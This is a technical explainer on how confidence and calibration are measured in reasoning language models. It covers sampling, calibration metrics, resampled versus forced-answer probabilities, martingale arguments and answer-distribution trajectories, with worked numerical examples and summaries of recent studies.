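# Confidence during chain-of-thought reasoning and final-answer probability in reasoning models

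## Reasoning models, their traces and how calibration is scored

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write an extended chain of thought before it gives a final answer. The trace is the text of that chain of thought, from the end of the question to the start of the answer. In the trace, the model often expresses doubt with phrases like "maybe" or "wait, let me recheck", then goes back and tries something else before settling on an answer. Researchers have several methods for getting a model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, and these methods can give different results.

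In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) gave a question about an image to Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model that takes both pictures and text, and told it to think before answering. The model interrupted itself six times in its trace with "wait" or something similar, then gave a wrong answer and rated its confidence at 9 out of 10. That rating is one possible measure of how sure the model was, but the six hesitations suggest lower confidence, and the probabilities the model computed as it wrote might give yet another figure. Choosing among these measures requires some knowledge of how the model produces its text.

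### From tokens to a trace and an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or sometimes single characters. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, gives a typical vocabulary size of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. In Barolo's example, after the words "The study found that", "participants" might get 8%, "women" 6% and "men" 5%, while thousands of other tokens share the rest.

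The software running the model then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The loop stops when the model produces a special end token or reaches a length limit. Always picking the most probable token is called greedy decoding, and it gives the same output every time. Most systems sample instead, which means that they draw the next token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature, written τ, sharpens or flattens those probabilities before the draw. In the notation of Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, simplified a little, token i with score zᵢ gets the probability

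p(i) = exp(zᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / τ)

At temperature τ = 1, the probabilities are the ones the model learned. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. Lowering τ to 0.5 changes these to 0.94 and 0.06, and raising it to 2 changes them to 0.67 and 0.33. Because the probabilities change with temperature even when the model and the text stay the same, a probability reported without its temperature is hard to interpret.

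A reasoning model generates its trace and its answer by the same process, one token at a time. It writes the trace, then a marker that closes the trace, then the answer, and every token of the answer depends on the question and the trace before it. The probability of an answer several tokens long is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditioned on the tokens before it. Because sampling is random, a second run on the same question can diverge early and reach a different answer. "The probability of the answer" can therefore mean its probability after one particular trace, or the share of many runs that produce it.

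The model generates its confidence rating in the same loop. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) treats a response as a trace, an answer and a confidence, in that order, with the model conditioning the confidence on the trace and answer. The 9 in the opening case was a token with its own probability, and "8" or "7" may have been almost as likely.

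### What reasoning training adds

Prompting an ordinary language model to write out intermediate steps improves its arithmetic and symbolic reasoning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how later methods built on this by generating many attempts, evaluating them with an outside signal, and making the successful ones more probable. Reasoning training does this at scale, usually on questions that a program can check, such as maths problems with known answers or coding tasks with tests. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

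*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. During training, the model wrote 16 outputs for each question. An output earned one reward for a correct final answer and another, of equal weight, for following the required format, which placed the reasoning between a pair of markers. The training algorithm then scored each output relative to its group by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 outputs are correct and all 16 are well formatted, the correct ones score +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. The update then makes the tokens in the correct outputs more likely and those in the wrong outputs less likely. If all 16 are instead correct, or all 16 wrong, they earn the same reward and the comparison provides no signal.

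This reward does not depend on what the trace contains. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that the objective reinforces any trace that leads to a correct answer. A correct answer earns the same reward whether the trace is hesitant or confident, and whether the model derived the answer or guessed it. So the basic recipe gives a model no incentive to express the right level of confidence.

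Traces still take on a recognisable shape. R1-Zero's traces grew steadily longer over training, reaching hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and at one point "wait" suddenly became much more frequent in passages of reflection. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) names four habits that help a model improve under this kind of training: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the desired result. Only verification and backtracking look like doubt. In *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025), verification means checking steps against rules or data, and backtracking means returning to an earlier stage to fix a mistake or explore another route. Phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively" often mark the change of direction, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025). Wording that signals doubt in this way, including "maybe" and "I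 think", is called a hedge.

A hedge in a reasoning trace may not indicate low confidence. If rechecking the work tends to produce correct answers, the reward will make "wait" more probable, perhaps even when the current answer is already correct. Some hedges may also reflect the style a model was trained to write in. DeepSeek first trained DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, on thousands of examples of conversational, human-like thinking, and later added a reward for keeping the trace in one language.

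How much a trace can reveal depends partly on the amount of thinking, which developers now build into training. The models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), for example, offer three levels of reasoning effort, each with its own length penalty. A trace may also leave out some of the reasoning. *OpenAI's new Astra model has private thoughts* (Chivers, September 2026) described existing frontier models as writing their ideas down in English in a scratchpad. OpenAI's Astra, by contrast, uses a technique that makes less of the thinking visible, as The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported.

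### Where to look for confidence

Researchers can estimate a model's confidence from four sources. The first is the probability the model assigns to its answer. The second is its stated confidence, the number or phrase it gives when asked how sure it is. The third is the wording of the trace, which they can assess by counting the hedges or judging how certain the passage sounds. The fourth is the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute for each token on the way to the next-token probabilities.

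A single token may have thousands of activations at each layer, and researchers can't interpret them by inspection, so they train a probe to read them. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) defines a probe as a small classifier trained on the frozen internal activations of a larger model. To build a probe for confidence, researchers run the model on questions with known answers, save the activations, and label each run as right or wrong. The simplest version averages the activations over all the tokens, multiplies each number in the average by a learned weight, and adds the results into one score, which is then converted into a probability of being correct. Training changes the probe's weights but not the model's. Researchers then have to test the probe on questions that weren't used in training. Success on this test shows only that the activations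 contain information about correctness, not whether the model uses that information when it answers.

### Scoring confidence against correctness

The same test applies to a confidence from any source. It uses a set of questions with known answers. Each answer i has a confidence pᵢ between 0 and 1 and an outcome cᵢ, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A rating of 9 out of 10 becomes pᵢ = 0.9.

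A model's confidence is calibrated when a fraction p of the answers it gives with confidence p are correct. Calibration is a property of many answers together. A single wrong answer given with 90% confidence does not prove that the model is miscalibrated, because a calibrated model would get about one in ten such answers wrong.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, turns the definition into a number. Sort the answers into bins by confidence (Yang and colleagues use ten bins of equal width). In each bin b, take the gap between the share correct, acc(b), and the average confidence, conf(b). Then average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers n(b) out of the total N:

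ECE = Σ (n(b) / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

The Brier score skips the bins and takes the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1 / N) × Σ (pᵢ − cᵢ)²

Lower is better for both measures. The Brier score penalizes confident errors more heavily, so a wrong answer given with 0.9 confidence scores 0.81, compared with 0.36 at 0.6 confidence.

The third measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It measures discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Sarfati and colleagues explain it as a bet that, when one correct answer and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, with a tie counting as half a win. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and a value of 1 means every correct answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

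As an example of all three, a model might give ten answers at 0.9 confidence, of which seven are correct, and ten at 0.6, of which six are correct.

The gap between average confidence and accuracy is 0.2 in the upper bin and 0 in the lower. Each bin holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.10.

For the Brier score, the squared errors sum to 7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81 = 2.50 in the upper group and 6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36 = 2.40 in the lower group. Dividing the total of 4.90 by the twenty answers gives a score of 0.245.

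AUROC compares each of the 13 correct answers with each of the 7 wrong ones, which makes 91 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 28 pairs and the lower in 18, and the other 45 are ties. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (28 + 22.5) / 91, or about 0.55. About half of the pairs tie because only two confidence values are in use, and this moves the AUROC towards 0.5.

Now keep the same twenty answers, 13 right and 7 wrong, and change only the confidences.

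| Confidence assigned | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for the first ten, 0.6 for the second ten | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.55 |
| 0.7 for the first ten, 0.6 for the second ten | 0 | 0.225 | 0.55 |
| 0.65 for all twenty | 0 | 0.228 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 for the 13 correct, 0.95 for the 7 wrong | 0.33 | 0.316 | 1.00 |

Lowering the 0.9 confidence to 0.7 fixes the calibration completely but doesn't change AUROC, which depends only on the order of the confidences. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.65, the model's average accuracy, also brings the ECE to zero, but the confidence is then useless for finding errors. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) warn in *CALIBER* about this way of appearing well calibrated. In the last row, by contrast, the confidences are far too high for a model that is wrong a third of the time, but a threshold of 0.97 identifies every mistake.

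The Brier score can be hard to interpret because it responds to both properties. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that it splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. In the worked example, the calibration term, which is the squared gap averaged over the answers, adds 0.02. Resolution, which rewards groups whose accuracy differs from the overall average, subtracts only 0.0025. The uncertainty term is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275 and depends only on the share of answers that were right. The uninformative 0.65 beats the original confidences because it removes all of the overconfidence and loses almost no resolution. Because the uncertainty term changes with accuracy, Brier scores from tests of different difficulty are hard to compare. On a test where the model gets 95% right, a constant confidence of 0.95 scores below 0.05 even though it does nothing to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

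ECE can also mislead because errors within a bin can cancel. If a bin holds ten answers at 0.81 confidence, all correct, and ten at 0.89, seven of them correct, its average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85. The bin then adds nothing to the ECE, even though the more confident answers were less accurate. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. For the last row of the table, it is 0.326 if 0.95 and 0.99 fall in the same bin and 0.339 if they do not. Small samples are a more common problem. A perfectly calibrated model answering ten questions at 0.9 confidence would get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time, so the worked example is weak evidence of overconfidence.

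The best measure depends on how the confidence will be used. Deciding which answers to pass to a human checker requires discrimination, meaning that confidence tends to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, whereas calculating the expected loss from mistakes requires calibrated probabilities. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC, which measures discrimination, because stated confidence is often badly scaled and agreement among a handful of samples can take only a few values. That is a fair choice for comparing signals, but a high AUROC does not show that answers given 0.9 confidence are correct 90% of the time.

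All three scores compare a confidence value with an outcome, without using the trace. Yang and colleagues point out that a model could reach a low ECE just by learning how often it succeeds on easy and hard questions, even if its confidence did not depend on whether its reasoning was valid. It might also get a fairly good AUROC this way, since more of the correct answers come from easy questions.

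## Choosing which probability to measure

The scores in the previous section apply to any confidence value. The probabilities a model computes as it writes can give at least four such values for the same answer, and these can differ widely.

### Four probabilities for one answer

The final-answer probability, p(a | q, c), is the probability of the tokens of an answer a, given the question q and the complete trace c, including the marker that closes it. A single run is enough to measure it if the software provides token probabilities.

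Another run would have produced a different trace. Averaging over all the traces the model could have written gives

p(a | q) = Σ p(c | q) × p(a | q, c), summed over all traces c

Nobody can list all the possible reasoning traces, so researchers run the model many times on the same question and calculate the share of runs that end in the answer *a*.

They can also restart the model partway through a trace. Let cₖ be the prefix made of the first k tokens. The resampled answer probability from that prefix is

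pₖ(a) = Σ p(r | q, cₖ) × p(a | q, cₖ, r), summed over all ways r of finishing the trace

Researchers estimate pₖ(a), the probability of answer a given the question and the first k tokens of reasoning, by sampling several continuations of that prefix and calculating the fraction that end in a. With an empty prefix, p₀(a) is p(a | q), the probability of a averaged over possible reasoning traces. When the prefix contains all n tokens of the trace, no reasoning is left to sample, so pₙ(a) is the final-answer probability.

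The forced-answer probability, fₖ(a), is the probability that the model answers a when it must answer immediately after the same prefix, with no more reasoning. In the usual procedure, described in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026), researchers append the end-of-thinking marker and the opening words of an answer after each step of the trace, then sample the continuation. At the end of the trace, fₖ and pₖ are equal if the appended text matches what the model would have written.

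The two probabilities differ even before the trace begins. f₀(a) is the probability of answering a with no reasoning, while p₀(a) is the probability of answering a after the reasoning the model is about to do. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) and *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) use separate symbols for them, because "the probability of the answer given the question" could mean either. The phrase has a third meaning in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026), where p(A | P) is the answer distribution when the model has written a trace but a mask stops the answer tokens from drawing on it.

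All four are probabilities that the model will write a, not that a is correct. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) describes "committed failures", in which the model takes a wrong path early and repeats the mistake in every sample, so agreement between samples can't reveal it. These failures may be uncommon on standard benchmarks. In *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026), Wang and Zhu looked at 2,912 cases from a maths and a science benchmark in which continuations from a prefix mostly agreed, and found a wrong answer in 63 (2.2%).

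### Sixty runs against forty

Suppose a model writes 100 traces for one question. Sixty end in answer A and forty in answer B, and in every run the final-answer probability of the answer given is 0.99. If the remaining 0.01 always belongs to the other answer, then

p(A | q) = 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.598

In each run, the model assigns 99% probability to its final answer after writing the trace, yet a new run has only about a 60% chance of ending in A. The figures differ because the 99% is conditional on one particular trace, while the 60% takes into account all the traces the model might write. Someone with a single run sees only the 0.99 and can't distinguish this question from one on which all hundred runs agree.

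Whether a run ends in A is a yes-or-no outcome with variance 0.598 × 0.402 = 0.240. Once the trace is complete, the remaining variance is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, about 4% of the total. The other 96% comes from which trace the model happened to write. The final-answer probability leaves this variation out because it is conditioned on a single trace.

The correct answer isn't given in the example. If it is A, fresh runs are right 59.8% of the time and a confidence of 0.99 is too high by 39 points. If it is B, they are right 40.2% of the time, and if it is neither, they are never right. The resampled probability is 0.598 in all three cases, so it also needs to be checked against outcomes. The next section covers how far final-answer probabilities exceed accuracy in real models.

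A hundred runs also give only a rough estimate of the share. For a share of 60 in 100, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 0.05.

### Why the resampled probability has no expected trend

Every way of finishing a trace begins with some next token. The resampled probability at one prefix is therefore an average of the resampled probabilities one token later:

pₖ(a) = Σ p(w | q, cₖ) × pₖ₊₁(a), summed over all next tokens w

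Here pₖ₊₁(a) is the value after the model adds w to the prefix. The right-hand side is the expected value of pₖ₊₁(a) when the model samples its own next token, which equals the current value. A sequence with this property is called a martingale. *Martingale Foresight Sampling* (2026) compares it to a fair game, in which a player's expected holdings after the next bet equal their current holdings. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) and *BRIAR* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) both prove that the probability that a trace will end in the correct answer has this property.

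For example, A might have probability 0.6 and B 0.4 after a given prefix. The next token is either "so", with probability 0.75, which raises A to 0.7, or "but", with probability 0.25, which lowers A to 0.3. The expected probability of A after this token is 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6, the same as before it.

The probability of the leading answer behaves differently. After "so", A leads with 0.7. After "but", B leads with 0.7. The top probability rises from 0.6 to 0.7 whichever token comes. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which holds for any convex function, and taking a maximum is one:

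E[max pₖ₊₁(a)] ≥ max E[pₖ₊₁(a)] = max pₖ(a)

On average, then, the top probability can't fall along a trace, while the probability of the correct answer stays the same. In the 60/40 example, the top probability rises from 0.598 to 0.99 in every trace. If A is correct, its average final probability across the hundred traces is still 0.598.

A growing concentration on one answer is therefore weak evidence about what the reasoning achieved. It would appear whether the model worked the problem out during the trace or picked an answer at random and kept to it. It doesn't prove overconfidence either, since any model that settles on an answer has to concentrate its probability there. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) found, using its own measures, that uncertainty falls similarly along correct and incorrect traces, with the averages separating only in some stretches.

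Reasoning still improves accuracy, but p₀(a) already includes the effect of the reasoning to come, so the improvement appears as a difference between f₀ and p₀ and not as a rise in pₖ. The improvement can be small on forecasting questions. Sarfati and colleagues found that a forecasting model forced to answer immediately gave the answer it most often reached when allowed to reason freely on 67% of test questions, and that free reasoning was only 1.9 percentage points more accurate.

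The martingale property also limits how much the probability of a correct ending can swing along a trace. *BRIAR* shows that if this probability starts at V, its expected squared changes, including the final move to 1 (correct) or 0 (incorrect), add up to exactly V(1 − V), which is at most 0.25. A jump of 0.3 adds 0.09 to this sum, so traces of any length can contain at most 2.8 such jumps on average. If measurements showed dozens per trace, they would probably reflect sampling noise.

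All this assumes that the trace and the continuations come from the same sampling procedure, with the same limit on total length, and that nobody has picked the traces by how they turned out. Published curves often break one of these conditions:

- **Selection by outcome.** Among the sixty runs that end in A, the probability of A rises from 0.598 to 0.99. Among the other forty it falls to 0.01. A plot of correct traces alone will show a rise even if the full set is flat.
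- **Greedy traces.** Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, resample at temperature 1 from a base trace that they decode greedily. In the example above, greedy decoding would always choose "so", and A would go to 0.7 every time.
- **Dropping finished traces.** Easy questions tend to finish early, so averages over the traces still running describe harder and harder questions. Zhou and colleagues measured this with forced answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy among unfinished traces fell by 8.3 points. The traces that kept going had improved by 8.5 points, and the departure of the others took away 16.8.
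- **Checkpoints at a percentage of the length.** Nobody can locate the 90% point of a trace until the trace has ended, so choosing it uses information about the future.

That last condition may explain a result from Wang and Zhu, who resampled from prefixes covering 10%, 20% and so on of each trace. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, agreement among continuations from Qwen3-32B in thinking mode fell from 81% at the halfway point to 68% at nine-tenths. They suggest that later tokens disturb an answer the model could already reach. But continuations from the halfway point would also generate such tokens, which should already have lowered their agreement. The choice of checkpoints, or a different length limit for continuations, seems a more likely cause.

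### Forced answers and stated confidence can drift

No similar identity relates fₖ to fₖ₊₁. A forced answer doesn't average over the reasoning that would have followed, so its probability can have a predictable trend.

Zhou and colleagues work out how large the trend must be. They call the probability that the forced answer is correct the commitment, and the probability that the model will finish with a correct answer the verdict. The two coincide at the end of the trace. Seen from an earlier prefix, the expected commitment at the end must therefore equal the present verdict, which gives

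pₖ(a) − fₖ(a) = the expected total change in f between here and the end of the trace

with a as the correct answer. If more reasoning will tend to improve the forced answer, f lies below p and should rise. If it will tend to spoil the answer, f lies above p and should fall. Two traces can both have a 50% chance of ending correct while their forced answers are right 75% and 25% of the time. Stopping now would help in the first case and hurt in the second, and the resampled probability alone can't separate them.

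In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the gap was usually small once the forced answer was correct. Zhou and colleagues ran four new continuations from each of 379 such places in the reasoning. Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average, and all four continuations kept the correct answer at 348 of the 379 places.

They then made the two measures disagree by inserting a sentence into the trace at 90 of the points. The sentence claimed that there had been an earlier mistake and gave a wrong number as the correct answer. When the model was forced to answer immediately afterwards, it was correct only 32.2% of the time and gave the planted number 64.4% of the time. When they instead let the model go on reasoning and resampled the rest of the trace, 93.6% of continuations ended in the correct answer, compared with 94.4% without the inserted sentence.

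Early in a trace the gap tends to reverse, with forced answers correct less often than free continuations. Wang and Zhu cut Qwen3-32B's traces on MATH-500 at 10% of their length. On 70% of the problems at least three-quarters of the free continuations were correct, but the forced answer was correct on only 34%. For the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, all eight continuations reached −50, but the forced answer was 50. For another problem, whose answer was 256, the forced answer was 4, an intermediate value in the calculation.

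Wang and Zhu's data support a weaker claim than their conclusion that the model knows the answer before it can say it. A continuation from the 10% point has room to solve the whole problem, and this model solved 82% of the problems in a single run from the start. The martingale property therefore implies high success from an early prefix, even if the answer isn't present in the prefix.

They also prove that the gap can't exceed the total variation distance between the free and forced answer distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability across answers. A gap of 0.5 therefore means the forcing text has moved at least half of the probability to different answers. The size of the gap also depends on how the forcing text is worded. Prompts that opened a box for the answer, the usual format for maths problems, gave gaps of 39 to 45 points, and other wordings gave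 56 to 94. This makes a forced-answer probability hard to interpret without the exact text that produced it. *VERS* (2026) compared two ways of stopping at the same point, after four forced answers in a row had agreed. Returning the agreed answer was right 39.5% of the time, while closing the thinking and letting the model write an answer was right 49.4%.

The choice between forcing and resampling can also change which parts of a trace seem important. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) applied both methods to maths traces from a 14-billion-parameter model, with 100 samples at each sentence. Forced answers shifted most at sentences that carried out calculations, while resampled answers shifted most at sentences that made a plan or expressed uncertainty, including backtracking. The difference arises because the answer may depend on a calculation that the model is certain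 to carry out once it has chosen its plan. Resampled answers then improve as soon as the plan is in place, but forced answers stay poor until the calculation appears.

There is even less reason to expect stated confidence to follow the martingale rule. When a model writes "80%", nothing in the sampling process makes that number the average of those it would write later. Stated probabilities are often inconsistent with each other even at one moment. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models for the probabilities of logically related events built from stock returns, and computed the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee by betting against them. That profit is zero if the probabilities are coherent. They found substantial incoherence, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*,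 used a second model to score the beliefs that models express as they reason, and found that these beliefs shift predictably.

Any model that samples its text token by token satisfies the martingale property for pₖ, even one with random weights, so satisfying it is no sign of good judgement. Tests of stated beliefs are different because a model can fail them. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) studies another version of the property, in which the model answers a question repeatedly with its earlier answers in view. Whether any of these quantities is the model's credence is a question for later.

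### Following the whole distribution

So far each probability has belonged to one answer. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, keep the resampled probabilities of all the answers at every prefix. For a given question and trace, the answer-distribution trajectory is the sequence

T = (p₀, p₁, …, pₙ)

in which each pₖ is a full distribution over answers. Replies that a program can't parse count as a separate answer.

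Two common summaries discard part of this. The endpoint is the answer with the highest probability in pₙ. The entropy curve records H(pₖ) = −Σ pₖ(a) ln pₖ(a) at each step, which is 0 when one answer has all the probability and largest when all answers are equally likely. Entropy doesn't depend on which answer has which probability, so a trace that gives A 90% throughout has the same curve as one that gives B 90% throughout. Different paths can also share both the curve and the endpoint. With two possible answers, the last two paths below have the same entropy at every step and the same endpoint, but in the first of them B was more probable until the last step.

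| Probability of A | Final leader | Switches | Path length | Commitment time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 → 0.9 → 0.9 | A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 → 0.4 → 0.9 | A | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.9 → 0.6 → 0.9 | A | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |

A switch is a change in the leading answer, or in the set of leaders if there is a tie, from one checkpoint to the next. A separate count records returns to an earlier leader. Path length is the sum of the total variation distances between neighbouring distributions. Directness is the distance from start to finish divided by the path length, which is 1 for the second path and 0 for the third. Commitment time is the earliest point, as a fraction of the trace, from which a single answer stays at or above a threshold until the end. The threshold is 0.8 here and in the experiments. The third path starts above it but dips to 0.6, so it commits only at the last step. The effective number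 of remaining answers is exp(H), which is about 1.4 for a 90/10 split and 2 for an even one.

If the correct answer is known, the trajectory also shows how a trace succeeded or failed. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues distinguish eight cases by when the correct answer is the most probable.

| Outcome of the run | Name | When the correct answer leads |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Stable success | Throughout |
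| Correct | Rescue | Not at the start, but at the end |
| Correct | Detour success | At the start and end, with a gap between |
| Correct | Fragile success | Not at the end |
| Wrong | Never discovered | Never |
| Wrong | Escape | At the start, but not at the end |
| Wrong | Failed rescue | Only somewhere in the middle |
| Wrong | Stochastic miss | At the end |

They suggest that escapes and failed rescues can reveal overthinking, in which further reasoning leads the model away from a correct answer. The 60/40 example is a reason for caution. If A is correct, it starts in the lead with a 59.8% chance of being the final answer, and about 40% of the runs count as escapes. But those escapes are only the failures expected from the start. If B is correct, the same forty traces count as rescues. To establish that the extra reasoning did harm, researchers would need to show that an answer forced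 earlier would have been right more often.

The researchers tested sixteen open-weight models with 1.5 to 34 billion parameters on arithmetic word problems (GSM8K and SVAMP), science questions (ARC), and algebra problems (MATH). For each question, they sampled one trace of up to 600 tokens and ran 16 continuations from every 16th token. Only one model, a 7-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1, had the long-form reasoning training that defines a reasoning model. The results mostly describe ordinary models thinking step by step, in traces much shorter than those of a reasoning model.

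Models with similar accuracy had quite different mixtures of the eight cases. Traces from different models on the same question could have nearly matching entropy curves but different leading answers. Differences between traces from the same model on the same benchmark were the largest source of variation in every measure, accounting for about 60% of the variance in switching rate and 64% of the variance in commitment time. Each of these traces came from a different question, so those percentages combine differences between questions with differences in how the model reasons.

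The most accurate quarter of the model and benchmark pairs averaged 78.8% correct. Compared with other models on the same benchmark, they spread probability over fewer answers, switched answers less and committed earlier. The quarter with the shortest traces showed the opposite pattern. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues take this to mean that different goals favour different patterns, but the short traces averaged 56 tokens and 18.6% accuracy, which looks more like failure than efficiency. Comparisons between matched models are more informative. In six pairs, the instruction-tuned version had narrower distributions, fewer switches, earlier commitment and higher accuracy than its base version. Larger models tended to differ from smaller ones in the same ways, but less consistently. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 in four models spread the probability over more answers and delayed commitment.

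Sixteen continuations give noisy estimates of some of these measures. If A and B each stay at a true probability of 0.5, the more common answer in 16 samples will have an average share of 0.60, and about 64% of the steps between checkpoints will show a false switch. With a true split of 0.8 to 0.2, only about 1% will. Sampling noise also affects commitment time. An answer with a true probability of 0.9 falls below the 0.8 threshold in about 7% of samples of 16, so over ten checkpoints roughly half of all traces would show at least one false dip. Some of the switching and late commitment in the more uncertain models may be sampling noise.

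### What resampling costs

More continuations would reduce the noise, but the compute required rises quickly. With m continuations at each checkpoint and a checkpoint every s tokens, a trace of n tokens needs about m × (n/s + 1) continuations. If a continuation is about as long as the part of the trace it replaces, the total is roughly m × n² / (2s) tokens, which grows with the square of the trace's length. With the settings used by Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues, a 600-token trace needs 624 continuations and about 180,000 tokens. The traces that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 4,208 tokens, and a trace of that length would need 4,224 continuations and nearly 9 million tokens.

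Extra samples reduce the error slowly, because it shrinks with the square root of their number. For a probability near 0.5, the standard error is 0.18 with 8 samples, 0.125 with 16 and 0.035 with 200. Bigelow and colleagues drew 200 samples at every position for 100 multiple-choice questions and two 8-billion-parameter models, generating 1.77 billion tokens. The measured error fell at almost exactly the predicted rate.

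At that resolution most of the jitter disappears. The curves stay flat or drift slowly for long stretches, then change sharply at a few points, sometimes within one token. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) introduced the method to find such points, which it calls forking tokens. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) uses 64 continuations per position to look for single tokens at which the chance of success drops suddenly. It stops resampling a trace once that chance has stayed at zero for 20 tokens in a row, to save computation.

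Because the curves are mostly smooth, neighbouring positions carry much of the same information. Bigelow and colleagues therefore detect the sharp changes first, then pool samples from the positions between them. With a checkpoint every four tokens, pooling made 30 samples about as accurate as 100 without it. Pooling with wider spacing cut total computation to an eighth, with a small increase in error. At sharp changes, where the answer distribution shifted by 0.2 or more in one step, pooling was slightly less accurate than the raw counts, and in development tests the method's 90% intervals contained the reference value only 48% to 64% of the time.

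Forcing an answer skips the remaining reasoning, so it takes far less compute, by a factor of 50 to 70 according to Sarfati and colleagues. They call forced answering a near-exact stand-in for their forecasting model's committed answer and confidence, but only 67% of the answers matched, so this overstates the agreement even for forecasting. On MATH-500, forced answers at the 10% point were right about half as often as free continuations, so substituting them would badly misrepresent the early trace.

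## Measuring the final-answer probability after reasoning

The procedure for measuring the final-answer probability depends on whether the answer comes from a fixed list of options or is free text.

### Reading the probability

For a multiple-choice question, let the model finish its trace, find the position where the answer letter belongs, and read the probability of each option's letter there. Some of the probability usually goes to other tokens, such as a space or a bracket, so divide by the total for the options:

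P(o) = p(o) / Σ p(o′), summed over all options o′

If the answer token A has probability 0.72, B has 0.06, and C and D have 0.01 each, the total is 0.80 and A's renormalised probability is 0.90. The total is worth recording because A would also get 0.90 if the total were 0.08 with the same proportions. In that case, most of the probability would be on other tokens, and the reading would probably be from the wrong position. Many vocabularies also have separate tokens for "A" with and without a leading space, and their probabilities need to be added together.

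The probability of a free-form answer tends to fall with its length. A one-token answer at 0.9 has a probability of 0.9, but an answer of four tokens, each at 0.9, has a probability of 0.66. A common correction is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which gives 0.9 in both cases. However, the geometric mean is not the probability of the answer, and it can hide a low-probability token. Nine tokens at 1 and one at 0.3 have a geometric mean of 0.89, although the model would write that answer only 30% of the time.

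The second problem is that the same answer can be written in different ways. If "1/2" has probability 0.55 and "0.5" has 0.40, the value they share has probability 0.95, which neither string's probability reflects. The solution is to sample several answers after the same trace, group those that mean the same thing, and use each group's share of the samples as its probability. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) lists exact match, word overlap above a threshold, and a judge model as ways to decide whether two answers agree. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) uses a model trained to judge whether one text implies another. Grouping errors affect the measured confidence, so a judge that merges different answers makes it too high.

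These measurements require token probabilities. Anyone running an open-weight model has them, but some commercial services return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, which may not include every answer option. Kumaran (2026) notes in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that many widely deployed reasoning models return no token probabilities.

### Reasoning raises confidence in wrong answers too

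In *Multiple Choice Questions*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) compared the probabilities that models assign to answer options with and without reasoning. They gave seven models, from Mistral-7B to GPT-4o, more than 15,000 questions on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. None of the seven was a reasoning model. One prompt asked for only the letter of the answer, and the other asked for at least three steps of reasoning first.

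All seven models gave their chosen option a higher average probability after reasoning, and the rise was larger for wrong answers than for right ones. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose in five models, from 0.11 to 0.28 in Llama-3.1-8B, for example, and fell slightly in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

Reasoning also changed which options the models chose, so Fu, Conde and colleagues repeated the comparison using only questions where a model picked the same option with and without reasoning. Accuracy on these questions is identical in the two conditions, so any change in ECE must come from the confidences. ECE rose with reasoning in all seven models, including from 0.06 to 0.21 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.07 to 0.09 in GPT-4o.

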